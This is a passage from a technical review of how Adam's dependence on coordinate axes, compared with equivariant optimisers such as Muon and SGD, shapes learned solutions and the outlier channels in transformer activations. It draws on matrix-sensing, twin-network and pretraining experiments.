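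DePavia and colleagues proved that for any rotation, however small, there is a dataset of this kind that, when rotated, makes signSGD learn the straight line x₁ = −x₂, perpendicular to the diagonal (1, 1), instead of a bent boundary. In their example, a rotation of 5.6 degrees was enough, and the new boundary was further from the best one than gradient descent's was. The proof covers signSGD with fixed output weights and a simplified loss, but Adam behaved the same way in experiments that trained every weight. Adam's dependence on the axes can evidently help or hurt. In transformers the usual axes seem to help, since Maes and colleagues found that Adam trains more slowly after a random rotation of the whole weight space.

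DePavia and colleagues also give a remedy. Before training, they rotate the weight space onto the eigenvectors of the average of gᵀg, where g is the gradient at randomly sampled weights. Adam's axes then rotate with the data, and Adam learns the bent boundary at every rotation they tried.

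## Controlled experiments in small models

Adam's path depends on the choice of axes, but the proofs do not show how much this changes the trained network, or whether it makes the network worse. Experiments on ordinary data rarely answer these questions, because nobody knows which of the many zero-loss solutions is the right one. Some small experiments therefore generate the data from a known solution. Others start two runs from different weights that compute the same function, so that only the optimiser and rounding errors can make those functions diverge.

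### Recovering a hidden matrix

Singh tested nine optimisers on matrix sensing, the task of recovering a hidden matrix from a limited number of measurements. The hidden matrix was 40 × 40 with rank 3, and each of the 462 measurements was its dot product with a known random matrix. A rank-3 matrix of this size has 231 degrees of freedom, half the number of measurements. But the model was not given the rank, and infinitely many 40 × 40 matrices fit all 462 measurements exactly.

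The model was a product UVᵀ of two 40 × 40 factors, which can represent a matrix of any rank. Singh initialised the weights close to zero, with a standard deviation of 0.001, and trained without weight decay until the loss fell below 10⁻⁷. The recovery error is the Frobenius norm of the difference between the learned and hidden matrices, divided by the norm of the hidden one, so it is 0 for a perfect answer and 1 for a matrix of zeros.

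Singh also measured the effective rank, exp(−Σ πᵢ log πᵢ), where πᵢ is the i-th singular value divided by the sum of all the singular values. Two equal singular values give an effective rank of 2, while values of 9 and 1 give 1.4.

The table shows averages over three random seeds, with each optimiser at the learning rate that gave it the lowest error. Scalar-Adam is Singh's name for Adam with a single second moment shared by all weights.

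| Optimiser | Equivariant | Recovery error | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | Yes | 0.000 | 3.0 |
| Gradient descent | Yes | 0.131 | 4.5 |
| Scalar-Adam | Yes | 0.201 | 5.4 |
| Shampoo | Yes | 0.286 | 7.0 |
| Lion | No | 0.425 | 10.6 |
| Signum | No | 0.445 | 7.8 |
| RMSProp | No | 0.527 | 12.8 |
| Adafactor | No | 0.543 | 10.7 |
| Adam | No | 0.573 | 14.4 |

All four equivariant optimisers had lower errors than the other five, but the gap between the closest runs was narrow. The worst equivariant run had an error of 0.313, and the best run from the other group had 0.337.

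Choosing the learning rate by recovery error also requires knowing the hidden matrix, which is unknown in practice. The choice of rate made little difference for Adam, whose error stayed between 0.56 and 0.58 over a hundredfold range. But gradient descent's error rose from 0.113 at a rate of 0.003 to 0.437 at 0.03, and Muon's was 0.915 at the lowest rate Singh tried. An equivariant optimiser can therefore do worse than Adam if its learning rate is poorly chosen. Making the starting weights ten times larger raised gradient descent's error to 0.318, as one would expect if its preference for low rank comes from starting with small weights, while Muon's error stayed at 0.000.

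Muon's success does not come from minimising the nuclear norm. For one of the three hidden matrices, Singh found another matrix that fits the measurements and has a slightly smaller nuclear norm (38.42 compared with 38.51), but Muon still recovered the hidden one.

The clean division into two groups did not hold for larger matrices. Singh repeated the experiment at five sizes from 64 × 64 to 256 × 256, with ten seeds and 40,000 steps instead of 20,000. Gradient descent, scalar-Adam and Muon still had lower average errors than Adam, RMSProp, Lion and Adafactor at every size. But Shampoo did worse than Adam at four of the five sizes, perhaps because Singh did not tune its damping constant. Signum recovered the hidden matrix almost exactly at all five sizes.

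Signum needs its learning rate to fall slowly. In the 40 × 40 problem, its error was 0.445 when Singh used a schedule of 20,000 steps, 0.054 with 40,000 and 0.000 with 60,000. It is unclear why a slower decay helps. In successful runs, the largest singular value of the momentum was only 1.1 to 1.3 times the second largest, so the momentum was not close to rank one. A rank-one momentum matrix would have a rank-one matrix of signs, which would make the updates favour low rank.

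Signum finds the low-rank answer even though it is not equivariant. Equivariance also does not guarantee success. For comparison, Singh built an equivariant rule with a flatter schedule, and its error was 0.609, slightly worse than Adam's.

### Separating the two effects of Adam's division

Adam's dependence on the axes and its relatively large steps for weights with small gradients could each raise the rank of the solution. Singh first varied both together by replacing Adam's denominator with

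(√v̂ + ε)ᵖ (s + ε)¹⁻ᵖ

where s is the square root of the average of v̂ over all the weights in both factors. Setting p = 1 gives Adam and p = 0 gives scalar-Adam. As p fell from 1 to 0, the recovery error dropped from 0.570 through 0.459, 0.348 and 0.260 to 0.201, and the effective rank dropped from 14.5 to 5.4. Momentum worked in the same way throughout, so it can't explain the change. The trend also held at four of five fixed learning rates, but not at the highest, 0.1, where the error was about 0.6 at both ends.

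To separate the two effects, Singh tried a version of Adam that shares the second moment along each row of a factor. This version is equivariant but still takes different step sizes in different rows. Its error was 0.461, which closed about 30 per cent of the gap between Adam and scalar-Adam. Singh attributes that 30 per cent to the broken symmetry and the rest to uneven step sizes. For effective rank, sharing along rows closed about 60 per cent of the gap.

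The 30 per cent is a rough estimate, because the row-sharing version's errors had a standard deviation of 0.106 over three seeds, about as large as its improvement over Adam. Sharing along rows also makes the steps within each row more even, so part of the improvement may come from that rather than from the restored symmetry.

Uneven steps have an advantage in speed. Scalar-Adam needed about eight times as many steps as Adam to fit the measurements.

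In a further test, the orientation of the axes affected which matrix Adam learned but hardly affected its average error. Singh ran Adam on twelve sensing problems from the original starting weights, a signed permutation of them, and four random rotations of them. The signed permutation and the rotations both moved the weights by about 1.4 times their norm. After the signed permutation, Adam learned the same matrix up to rounding error. After a rotation, it learned a matrix that differed from the original by 33 per cent on average, but the average recovery error was almost the same, at 0.537 compared with 0.544 from the original weights. The starting weights come from a distribution that is the same in every direction, so no set of axes can be better for Adam on average.

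### Twin networks

The queries and keys of an attention head have the same rotation symmetry as U and V. To test whether optimisers preserve it, Singh trained pairs of small transformers, called twins, on the same data in the same order. The task was to add two numbers modulo 47. Each network had two layers, four heads per layer and a residual stream of width 64.

In the main comparison, the second twin starts with the queries and keys of each head rotated, so both twins compute the same function before training. Singh used three other kinds of twin as controls. The first was an exact copy, to check that the code is deterministic. The second was a copy with random noise of size 10⁻⁷ added to the weights, to show how far rounding errors alone might make two runs diverge. The third was a network with fresh random weights, to show how far apart unrelated runs end up.

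After one step of Adam, the scores that the rotated twins gave to validation inputs differed by 0.36 per cent of their average size, about 12,000 times the difference between the noise twins. After 1,500 steps, the difference had grown to 77 per cent for the rotated twins, while the noise twins still differed by less than 0.002 per cent. The rotated twins' query-key products also differed by 56 per cent. A rotation inside a head does not change this product, so the twins had learned different attention scores, not just rotated copies of the same weights. Under SGD and scalar-Adam, the rotated twins ended within about 0.002 per cent of each other.

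With Muon, the rotated twins ended 85 per cent apart and the noise twins 87 per cent apart. Muon's training evidently amplifies tiny numerical errors, so the final distance cannot be used to test symmetry. After the first step, which is a better test, Muon's rotated twins agreed up to rounding error. Singh found the same first-step pattern in networks of up to six layers and width 256, including a language model that predicts text one character at a time. Adam's rotated twins differed by 0.2 to 1.1 per cent after one step, while those of the equivariant optimisers agreed to about 15 decimal places.

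The twin models trained with Adam had different weights but performed almost equally well. On modular addition, their validation accuracies differed by at most 0.23 percentage points. On text, one pair ended with validation losses of 1.579 and 1.585.

The optimisers also differed in the rank of what they learned. The query-key products have full rank from the start, so Singh measured the effective rank of their change during training, which averaged 12.3 for SGD, 14.2 for scalar-Adam and 17.1 for Adam. Validation accuracy was again similar, at about 40 per cent for all three. Singh trained without weight decay, which would have explicitly pushed these products towards low rank, so the gap could be smaller in ordinary training.

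If two trained networks differ only by a rotation inside each head, undoing the rotation and then averaging their weights does not raise the loss. Singh used this as another test. On text, averaging Adam's rotated twins after the best possible alignment raised the held-out loss by 0.052 nats (the unit of loss when it is computed with natural logarithms) above the twins' own average. For the equivariant optimisers, and for Adam's noise twins, averaging left the loss essentially unchanged. Averaging two unrelated Adam runs raised it by 1.72 nats, so the increase due to the axes is about 3 per cent as large.

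Even this small increase in loss from averaging mostly disappears if the twins train together before Singh rotates one of them. The increase was 0.002 to 0.003 nats after 100 shared steps on text and disappeared after 300, although the query-key products still differed by 28 per cent at the end of training. Rotated and unrotated copies of GPT-2-small, an older OpenAI language model, could also be averaged after fine-tuning without raising the loss. Rotation therefore affects averaging in practice only when networks train separately from the start or almost from the start.

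LoRA adapters show a much larger split at the first step. LoRA starts with B = 0, so the correction BA is zero and its twins compute the same function. The gradient for A contains B as a factor, so the first step changes only B. The whole correction after that step therefore comes from one Adam update, with no earlier weights to dilute its dependence on the axes. At that point, the corrections of Adam's rotated twins were 79 per cent apart, while those of the equivariant optimisers differed only by rounding error. By the end of training on text, Adam's corrections were 28 per cent apart, but the twins' held-out losses differed by only 0.0008 nats. Averaging the two corrections raised the loss by less than 0.00001 nats. They can be averaged without alignment because rotating the inner coordinates leaves the product BA unchanged.

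### Smaller steps do not remove the difference

Part of the difference between two optimisers can come from taking finite steps, and this part should vanish as the steps shrink. Singh tested this on four hyperspectral images, which record each pixel in a hundred or more narrow wavelength bands. Each image becomes an approximately low-rank matrix with one row per pixel and one column per band. The task was to fill in missing entries using a product of two factors with rank at most 48.

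Singh measured how far each learned matrix was from the one gradient descent had learned, comparing them at the same training loss of about 10⁻⁵. The table shows the results for an image of farmland in Indiana, at the lower of two sampling densities. Two gradient descent runs with different learning rates differed by 0.017 per cent on the same problem.

| Learning rate | Scalar-Adam's distance | Adam's distance |
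|---|---|---|
| 0.003 | 21.6% | 24.9% |
| 0.0001 | 3.8% | 17.7% |
| 0.000001 | 0.045% | 17.5% |

At the highest learning rate, Adam and scalar-Adam are about equally far from gradient descent's solution. As the learning rate falls, scalar-Adam approaches that solution but Adam does not. At the lowest rate, Adam's distance from it is 293 to 1,700 times scalar-Adam's across all four images and both densities, so finite step size does not explain why Adam finds a different matrix.

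Whether Adam's matrix predicts the missing entries worse than gradient descent's depends on how one chooses the learning rate. When Singh chose it by training loss alone, Adam's error on the missing entries was 29 to 74 per cent higher than gradient descent's on the two main images. When each optimiser used the rate that minimised its error on those entries, the difference ranged from 11 per cent in Adam's favour to 3 per cent in gradient descent's favour across all four images. On one image, Adam's solution even had a lower effective rank than gradient descent's at small steps.

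Singh's experiments all come from one single-author preprint, and most use small models. The split between twins is the firmest result, because it appeared in every configuration and an exact formula gives the difference after one step. The ranking of the optimisers is less secure, since it depends on the learning rate, training time and matrix size.

### Rotating the data

The axes in the sensing problem had no meaning, so rotating them made no difference to Adam's error on average. In DePavia and colleagues' two-dimensional classification problem, however, the structure of the data lines up with the axes, and a rotation destroys that alignment.

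One class has clusters centred at about (2.7, 1.2) and (2.7, −1.2), and the other has a single cluster at about (−2.9, 0). Each cluster has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The experiments trained two-layer ReLU networks on 10,000 points for 1,000 passes over the full dataset. Rotating the data by 5.6 degrees was enough to replace Adam's bent boundary with the diagonal x₁ = −x₂, while gradient descent's straight boundary rotated with the data. At 45 degrees the two boundaries coincided.

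DePavia and colleagues show these boundaries but not their error rates, which can be calculated from the positions of the clusters. Gradient descent's boundary misclassifies about 0.3 per cent of the points at any rotation, so a bent boundary can improve on it by at most 0.3 percentage points. The diagonal misclassifies about 3 per cent after the 5.6-degree rotation. Compared with gradient descent, Adam therefore loses about ten times as much accuracy in the wrong orientation in this example as it could gain in the right one.

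The dataset in the theorem depends on the rotation angle. For smaller rotations, the two classes must be further apart relative to the distance between the paired clusters, so a tiny rotation of a fixed dataset need not have this effect. The 5.6-degree example does not meet the theorem's conditions, but Adam still learned the boundary that the theorem gives.

Their remedy of rotating the weight space before training also needed a larger ε in Adam, which they raised from 10⁻⁸ to 3.0. Without the rotation, this larger ε made Adam's boundary nearly straight even on the original data, so the bent boundary at every angle required both changes.

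### Muon and the order of learning

A higher-rank solution does not always mean that the optimiser depends on the axes. Gradient descent and Muon are both equivariant, but from a small initialisation gradient descent fits the large singular values first, while Muon grows all of them at the same rate. Which works better depends on the data.

Singh tested this by adding many small singular values to the hidden rank-3 matrix. The table shows average recovery errors over ten seeds for additions of different sizes, where size is the addition's share of the sum of squared singular values.

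| Share outside the rank-3 part | Gradient descent | Muon | Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.112 | 0.000 | 0.542 |
| 1% | 0.214 | 0.191 | 0.555 |
| 4% | 0.351 | 0.354 | 0.597 |
| 12% | 0.549 | 0.580 | 0.685 |
| 25% | 0.727 | 0.752 | 0.776 |

Muon did better than gradient descent when the hidden matrix was almost exactly low-rank, and slightly worse once more than about 4 per cent of the matrix lay outside its rank-3 part. All three optimisers did badly when this remainder was large, because the number of measurements stayed at 462, which is too few to determine it.

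Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, looked for similar trade-offs in neural networks. They trained a convolutional network to recognise handwritten digits and added to every training image one bright pixel whose position indicated the correct digit. The network could learn to use the digit's shape, the pixel's position, or both. To see which it used, they tested it on images without the pixel and on images where the pixel's position matched the wrong digit.

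SGD relied mostly on the shape of the digit, while Muon ended up relying more on the pixel. But when the pixel was bright enough, Muon reached a higher accuracy than SGD on images without the pixel. The proposed explanation is that SGD learns the stronger feature first, which helps when that feature is the digit and hurts when it is the pixel, while Muon learns both at once. This limits the damage from a bright pixel but makes the network use a faint one. The comparison uses each optimiser's best accuracy during training, so it assumes that one knows when to stop training.

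In a second experiment, seven input sources encoded the numbers 1 to 4 in different ways, and the network had to map each number to a fixed vector at one of seven outputs. All inputs and outputs shared a 64 × 64 hidden layer. Training covered only 14 of the 49 combinations of input and output. SGD generalised to the other 35, with a hidden layer of approximately rank 4. A simplified Muon, with exact orthogonalisation and no momentum, fitted the 14 training combinations perfectly but failed on the rest, and its hidden layer had a much higher effective rank. The lower-rank solution generalised better here because the task had a shared structure of rank 4.

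Dragutinović and colleagues found a similar result in a two-layer transformer trained to count around a cycle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 or −3. When they tested it on steps of −2, the model trained with SGD did almost as well as on steps of 2, but the model trained with Muon did poorly. The SGD model relied more on one attention head than the other, while the Muon model used both more equally. They designed these tasks so that only a shared rule would generalise. They leave open whether the same failure occurs in large language models.

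Batch size may also matter. Jacobs and Burkholz (2026), in *From Parallel to Sequential*, argue that Muon's equal growth is mainly a property of training on the full dataset. In their simplified model, Muon keeps only the sign of the gradient along each singular direction. Suppose the true gradients along two directions are 4 and 1. Without noise, both steps are 1. If small batches add noise with a standard deviation of 10, the sign is correct more often for the larger gradient, and the average steps are 0.31 and 0.08. The first direction then grows almost four times as fast as the second, close to the ratio under gradient descent.

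Their equations assume that the noise is equally large in every direction, and for two-layer models they give a weaker ordering than gradient descent does. Jacobs and Burkholz also report that smaller batches led to lower effective rank in vision transformers and language models trained with Muon. But noise does not always restore gradient descent's behaviour. Muon and its simplified version still learned differently from SGD in the digit experiment and the 14-combination experiment of Dragutinović and colleagues, which also used random batches.

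## Training experiments on the causes of preferred axes in transformers

The twin experiments rotated coordinates inside attention heads. They show that Adam's axes affect what a network learns, but they don't show whether those axes produce outlier channels in the residual stream. To find the cause of outlier channels, researchers train language models with one suspected cause removed and check whether the stream's axes still stand out. Most measure this with kurtosis.

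### The kurtosis test

For a stream vector with coordinates x₁, …, x_d and mean μ, the kurtosis is

[(1/d) Σ (xᵢ − μ)⁴] / [(1/d) Σ (xᵢ − μ)²]²

The fourth power gives large coordinates much more weight than the square does. If 1,280 coordinates all come from the same Gaussian, the kurtosis is about 3. Making one of them 6 times the typical size raises it to only 3.8, but making it 20 times the typical size raises it to about 74. Kurtosis approaches its maximum, roughly d, when a single coordinate dominates the vector.

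Elhage and colleagues explain why the kurtosis should be 3 if the axes have no special role. Each feature then has a random direction in the stream. Drawing d independent Gaussian numbers and rescaling them to a vector of length one gives a random direction, so its coordinates look like Gaussian samples. A stream vector is a sum of such directions, each weighted by how strongly its feature is active. Since a weighted sum of independent Gaussians is Gaussian, the stream vector's coordinates look Gaussian too. With 1,280 coordinates, chance moves the kurtosis of a single vector by only about 0.14, so values in the tens or hundreds need another explanation.

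A kurtosis far above 3 is therefore good evidence of preferred axes, but a kurtosis of 3 does not rule them out. If every feature has its own axis and feature strengths follow a Gaussian distribution, the coordinates are Gaussian too, so their kurtosis is 3. Elhage and colleagues think this unlikely because they expect many features to be sparse, meaning inactive on most inputs. If each feature in this example were active 1 per cent of the time, with Gaussian strength when active, the kurtosis would be about 300. The test can also miss other kinds of alignment. A vector whose entries are all +1 or −1 is closely tied to the axes, but its kurtosis is 1, and a mixture of such vectors with heavy-tailed ones could average 3.

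### Ruling out normalisation and rounding

Elhage and colleagues worked with a model of 200 million parameters and a stream 1,280 coordinates wide. They counted any value above 6 in magnitude as an outlier. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 coordinates produced at least one outlier in a test batch of 128 sequences of 1,024 tokens. The kurtosis of the activations was far above 3, but it fell to almost exactly 3 when they applied a random rotation, as expected from the argument.

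They first suspected LayerNorm's gains and mean subtraction, but outliers can form without either. Their model with a single-scale RMSNorm, which has neither, had about the same kurtosis or a slightly higher one. Gains and mean subtraction might still make outliers worse.

Neel Nanda and Alex Silverstein had suggested numerical rounding as another cause of preferred axes. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so adding a small number to a large one loses some of the small one's digits. A network could reduce this error by keeping large and small features in separate coordinates. But when Elhage and colleagues rotated the trained model's weights, its loss hardly changed, so the model does not need its original axes to run accurately.

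Rounding could still matter during training, when the gradients span many orders of magnitude. To test this, Elhage and colleagues inserted fixed random rotations wherever a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream, and trained two models from scratch. One used the same rotation everywhere, and the other used a different rotation for each read and write. Both performed as well as the ordinary model, and the stream's kurtosis was almost exactly 3 in both.

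In the model with a shared rotation R, the layers receive y = xR instead of the stream vector x. Heavy tails appeared in y, much as in the ordinary model, but not in x. This is because, in terms of y, the model is the ordinary network with its weights stored along the ordinary axes, so Adam would follow the same path in both if the arithmetic were exact. The rotation changes only the coordinates in which the computer sums the stream. The outliers stayed with the axes of the weights, so rounding in those sums did not cause them.

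When each layer has its own independent rotation, coordinate 7 of one layer's input corresponds to a different direction in the residual stream from coordinate 7 of another's. The heavy tails nearly disappeared, even in the layers' own coordinates, and the small traces that remained were mainly in the early layers. Elhage and colleagues infer that the outliers depend on many layers using the same axes, and that a single layer has only a small effect.

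Adam was the most likely remaining cause, since it rescales each weight's update along the axes in which that weight is stored. Elhage and colleagues inferred this by elimination and did not train a model with a different optimiser. Weights and gradients are also rounded along those axes, so moving the axes does not separate the effect of rounding from Adam's. The researchers count the good performance under independent rotations as moderate evidence against rounding, and accept that some other mechanism may be involved.

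### Replacing Adam

Training the same network with a different optimiser is a more direct test. On TinyStories, a synthetic collection of simple children's stories, a transformer with 12 million parameters reached an excess kurtosis above 100 under Adam but stayed close to 0 under SGD with momentum. SGD needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss, which is practical only for a very small model.

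This comparison shows that the choice of optimiser can determine whether outliers form in a small model. It does not conclusively show that Adam's dependence on the axes is the reason, because SGD also lacks Adam's uneven step sizes and took a much longer path to the same loss. The comparison used one small architecture and one simple dataset, so it also cannot show that Adam is the main cause of outliers in large models.

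*From Attention to Activation* (Kaul, Ma and colleagues, 2024) reports a wider set of comparisons, using GPT-2 models with about 130 million parameters trained on web text. It also introduces OrthoAdam, a version of Adam that changes only its axes. For each weight matrix, OrthoAdam draws a random rotation before training, applies it to the matrix's gradient at each step, computes Adam's step in the rotated coordinates, and rotates the step back. Different matrices get different rotations, so the layers no longer share a set of axes in which Adam rescales their updates.

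Kaul and colleagues also modify attention by adding 1 to the denominator of softmax, a version they call softmax-1. Standard softmax forces each head's attention weights to sum to one, even when no earlier token is relevant, and many heads then put most of their attention on the first token, which is known as an attention sink. With softmax-1, a head can give little attention to every token.

The table shows results for models without biases. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so lower is better. The SGD runs were eight times as long as the others.

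| Optimiser | Normalisation | Softmax | Kurtosis | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | LayerNorm | Ordinary | 263.7 | 26.9 |
| Adam | LayerNorm | Softmax-1 | 244.7 | 26.5 |
| Adam | RMSNorm with gains | Softmax-1 | 230.4 | 26.6 |
| Adam | RMSNorm, single scale | Softmax-1 | 140.0 | 26.6 |
| RMSProp | RMSNorm, single scale | Softmax-1 | 70.5 | 27.4 |
| SGD with momentum | RMSNorm, single scale | Softmax-1 | 5.0 | 25.3 |
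| SGD | RMSNorm, single scale | Softmax-1 | 3.2 | 33.4 |
| OrthoAdam | RMSNorm, single scale | Softmax-1 | 3.0 | 26.8 |
| OrthoAdam | RMSNorm, single scale | Ordinary | 323.0 | 27.3 |
| OrthoAdam | RMSNorm with gains | Softmax-1 | 380.9 | 26.7 |
| OrthoAdam | LayerNorm | Softmax-1 | 188.4 | 26.6 |

With single-scale RMSNorm and softmax-1, the results fit the explanation based on Adam's axes. RMSProp does not average the gradient but still produces outliers, which suggests that dividing by the squared-gradient average causes them. OrthoAdam keeps that division, trains about as well as Adam, and removes the outliers.

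OrthoAdam does not help in the last three rows. LayerNorm and RMSNorm with gains treat the axes differently by design, so they can produce outliers under any optimiser. The row with ordinary softmax is harder to explain. Softmax acts on attention scores, which don't change when the stream is rotated, so it cannot favour a stream coordinate. An attention sink might create a very large vector at the first token, but a large vector in a random direction still has a kurtosis of 3. Something else in the setup must align this vector with the axes, and the comparison does not identify it.

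In longer runs, the first token seems to account for much of the effect. In another GPT-2 model of the same size, OrthoAdam without softmax-1 reduced kurtosis from 141.5 to 20.2 at later tokens but only from 514.9 to 446.4 at the first. In a Llama-style model, OrthoAdam alone made almost no difference at any position. Combining OrthoAdam with softmax-1 brought kurtosis below 11 at every position in both models. In Kaul and colleagues' largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, the combination reduced kurtosis from 351.9 to 3.0 at later tokens and from 1,656.5 to 3.1 at the first, while perplexity went from 13.4 to 13.3. Removing the outliers in these models required changes aimed at both attention sinks and outliers, although Kaul and colleagues regard the two as unrelated.

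### Adam in learned coordinates

In *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, He, Noci and colleagues (2024) tested SOAP, which runs Adam along axes computed from the gradients, and a version of Adafactor rotated in the same way. In models with 130 million parameters and an RMSNorm without a learned scale, both rotated optimisers greatly reduced outlier features compared with their unrotated versions.

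They define kurtosis differently. They first compute the root mean square of each channel over many tokens, then divide the average fourth power of these values by the square of their average square. The result is 1 when all channels have the same root mean square, and d, the number of channels, when only one channel is nonzero. In a model with 125 million parameters and a high learning rate, replacing AdamW (Adam with decoupled weight decay) with SOAP reduced this kurtosis from 61.4 to 5.1 and improved perplexity from 15.40 to 14.80, so fast training does not require large outliers.

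Adam's settings affect outliers too. Raising ε from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁵, which makes the step sizes more even, reduced this measure only to 43.6 in the same model. In a model with 7 billion parameters, it brought the peak below 10 but made training much slower. Lower learning rates also produced smaller outliers.

Changing the architecture can reduce extreme outliers without replacing Adam. Bobby He and colleagues removed the normalisation layers before each block, reduced the size of each block's output, and normalised the queries and keys to keep attention from concentrating on single tokens. At 7 billion parameters, the modified model matched the standard model's loss. Its kurtosis peaked below 10, while the standard model's exceeded 600 on average across layers. They suggest that extreme outliers come from the combination of normalisation layers and a coordinate-wise optimiser.

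An identity from their analysis helps to explain how the two could interact. Let X be the matrix of activations, with one row for each of n tokens and one column for each of d channels, scaled so that the average squared entry is 1. With K for their version of kurtosis,

n²d·K + Σᵢ≠ⱼ (XᵀX)ᵢⱼ² = Σₐ,ᵦ (XXᵀ)ₐᵦ²

The right side sums the squared dot products between tokens, including each token with itself, so it is large when the tokens have similar vectors. The second term on the left measures how strongly different channels vary together. Similar token vectors therefore require large outliers, strongly related channels, or both.

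A rotation leaves XXᵀ unchanged, so it can change only how the total is divided between the two terms on the left. Suppose all tokens have the same vector. If that vector lies on one axis, K equals d and the term for related channels is zero. If its entries all have equal size, K equals 1 and the term for related channels makes up the rest of the total. An architecture that makes tokens similar can therefore create a large shared component, and a coordinate-wise optimiser can concentrate that component in a few channels.

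The measurements are consistent with this account. In a standard model with 1.2 billion parameters, the layer with the most extreme outliers, where K peaked above 1,000, also had the most similar tokens, with an average correlation that peaked above 0.8. He and colleagues found that the association depends on whether the optimiser is coordinate-wise. They acknowledge that the identity does not prove that similar tokens cause outliers, because related channels could absorb the whole increase.

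### Removing the remaining causes at larger scale

In *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that switching to Muon was not enough to prevent outliers, even though Muon does not rescale individual weights. They trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each. In most of their Muon runs, they followed common practice and still used Adam for the embedding and unembedding.

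They combined Muon with an RMSNorm that has a single learned scale, and added a learned square matrix after the embedding and another before the unembedding. These matrices start as rotations and allow the embedding table to use different coordinates from the residual stream. The rotations inserted by Elhage and colleagues similarly allowed the stream to use different coordinates from the layers. After training, one can merge the learned matrices into the embedding and unembedding.

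| Optimiser for matrices | Optimiser for embeddings | Single-scale RMSNorm | Embedding projection | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | Adam | No | No | 1,818.56 |
| Muon | Adam | No | No | 1,575.12 |
| Muon | Muon | No | No | 361.35 |
| Muon | Adam | No | Yes | 703.23 |
| Muon | Adam | Yes | No | 66.69 |
| Muon | Adam | Yes | Yes | 0.04 |

Using Muon for the embeddings as well lowered the excess kurtosis to 361, but this model still had gains in its normalisation layers. Removing the gains lowered it more, to 67, even with Adam on the embeddings. Projections that separated Adam's axes from those of the residual stream then reduced it to almost zero.

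The table doesn't include a model trained entirely with Muon and without gains, which would show whether the projections matter only because of Adam. It also lacks a model trained with Adam and both changes to the architecture, which would show how much Muon contributes. Earlier experiments partly cover this second case, since Elhage and colleagues and Kaul and colleagues both found outliers under Adam without gains. The results suggest that either Adam or the gains can sustain outliers when the other is absent.

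Park and colleagues then trained a model with all three changes on one trillion tokens. It remained free of outliers, and training took about 2 per cent longer. This is strong evidence that large models do not need outliers, because the run was long and performance hardly dropped. In the runs of 100 billion tokens, the average score over ten benchmarks was 41.4 with all three changes and 41.5 with ordinary Adam training. When Park and colleagues rounded weights, activations and stored keys and values to 4 bits, the scores fell to 37.5 with the changes and 26.8 with ordinary Adam. Outliers matter in practice because a single very large value forces coarser rounding of the others.

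The outlier-free model still developed attention sinks, so a sink does not have to produce outliers. When OrthoAdam failed with ordinary softmax, some detail of that setup must therefore have combined with the sinks to produce the large kurtosis.

More recent experiments have reduced outliers by changing the architecture. In *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026), a normalisation layer with a learned gate, which tends to shrink coordinates with large values, kept activations small throughout the training of a 24-billion-parameter model. *μnit Scaling* (2025) tested a modified parametrisation in models of 1 to 13 billion parameters. It reports no outliers in the inputs to their attention and MLP blocks, while standard models of the same sizes had them, but it does not identify the mechanism. Both results show other ways to suppress outliers, but neither replicates the optimiser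 experiments.

Outliers also change position during training. In *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining*, Dong, Fan and colleagues (2026) tracked models during training in 4-bit arithmetic. The largest values moved from channel to channel early on and later settled in a small set of fixed channels. An explanation based on Adam therefore has to explain both the large values along the axes and the slow selection of particular channels. Dong and colleagues attribute the outliers to components of the architecture and do not test the Adam explanation.

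### Which axes help Adam

Elhage and colleagues saw no loss of performance when they rotated the coordinates in which Adam works, but Maes and colleagues saw a loss. Maes and colleagues left the network unchanged and, at each step, rotated the gradient, used Adam to compute an update from it, and rotated the update back before applying it. A rotation matrix for all 124 million weights of their GPT-2 model would have about 15 quadrillion entries, so they divided the weights into random groups of 768 and rotated each group.

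The experiments compared four scopes of rotation. A global rotation mixes weights across the whole network, and a layer-wise rotation mixes only those within the same layer. An output-wise rotation mixes only weights that lead into the same neuron, and an input-wise rotation only those that leave the same neuron. "Neuron" here includes a single coordinate of the residual stream.

Global rotation slowed training by 16 per cent for GPT-2 and by 96 per cent for a small vision transformer with 22 million parameters. Layer-wise rotation slowed training less, and input-wise rotation less still. Output-wise rotation did not slow it, and GPT-2 trained slightly better with it. The rotations barely affected ResNet-50, a convolutional image network. The slowdown comes from Adam, because when Maes and colleagues trained GPT-2 with SGD, global rotation made no difference, provided they turned off a fast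 attention routine that amplifies rounding errors.

Most of the disagreement with Elhage and colleagues is explained by which weights their rotations mix. Rotating the stream changes a reading matrix from W_in to RᵀW_in. Each column of W_in holds the weights that lead into one neuron, and the rotation mixes entries only within a column, so it is output-wise. In the embedding, it mixes only entries for the same token, which Maes and colleagues also found harmless. Unlike global and layer-wise rotations, it never mixes weights of different MLP neurons or different tokens. Training the shared-rotation model is equivalent to ordinary training apart from rounding, so only the model with independent rotations tests whether Adam benefits from the stream's axes.

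The writing matrices fit this explanation less well. Replacing W_out with W_out R mixes the weights that leave the same neuron, so it is an input-wise rotation. Maes and colleagues found that input-wise rotations slowed training somewhat, but they also applied them to reading matrices, where they mix weights belonging to different MLP neurons. That may have caused the slowdown, although confirming it would require a test that rotates only the writing matrices. The two groups also trained different models, and one compared final loss while the other compared training speed.

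The same difference in measures may explain why OrthoAdam seems to perform almost as well as Adam, although it rotates each weight matrix at random. In the shorter runs, its perplexity was 26.8 and Adam's was 26.6, a difference of less than 0.01 nats in the loss. Late in training, the loss falls so slowly that a gap this small can correspond to a noticeable number of extra steps.

Maes and colleagues trained GPT-2 faster with Adam by rotating its coordinates away from the usual axes. Every few hundred steps, they computed the singular value decomposition of each layer's gradient, G = UΣVᵀ, and ran Adam in the coordinates given by U and V. Like the results for SOAP, this shows that the usual axes, though better than random ones for Adam, are not the best available.

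It is unclear which property of the axes Adam benefits from. After training under a global rotation, Adam's squared-gradient averages vary less across weights, so it adapts its step sizes less to individual weights. This may explain the damage from random rotations, but not the gain from singular vectors. OrthoAdam may therefore make Adam's steps more even as well as change its axes, so its success does not isolate the effect of the axes.

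Maes and colleagues tested three assumptions that theorists use to explain Adam's performance, and none predicted all the results:

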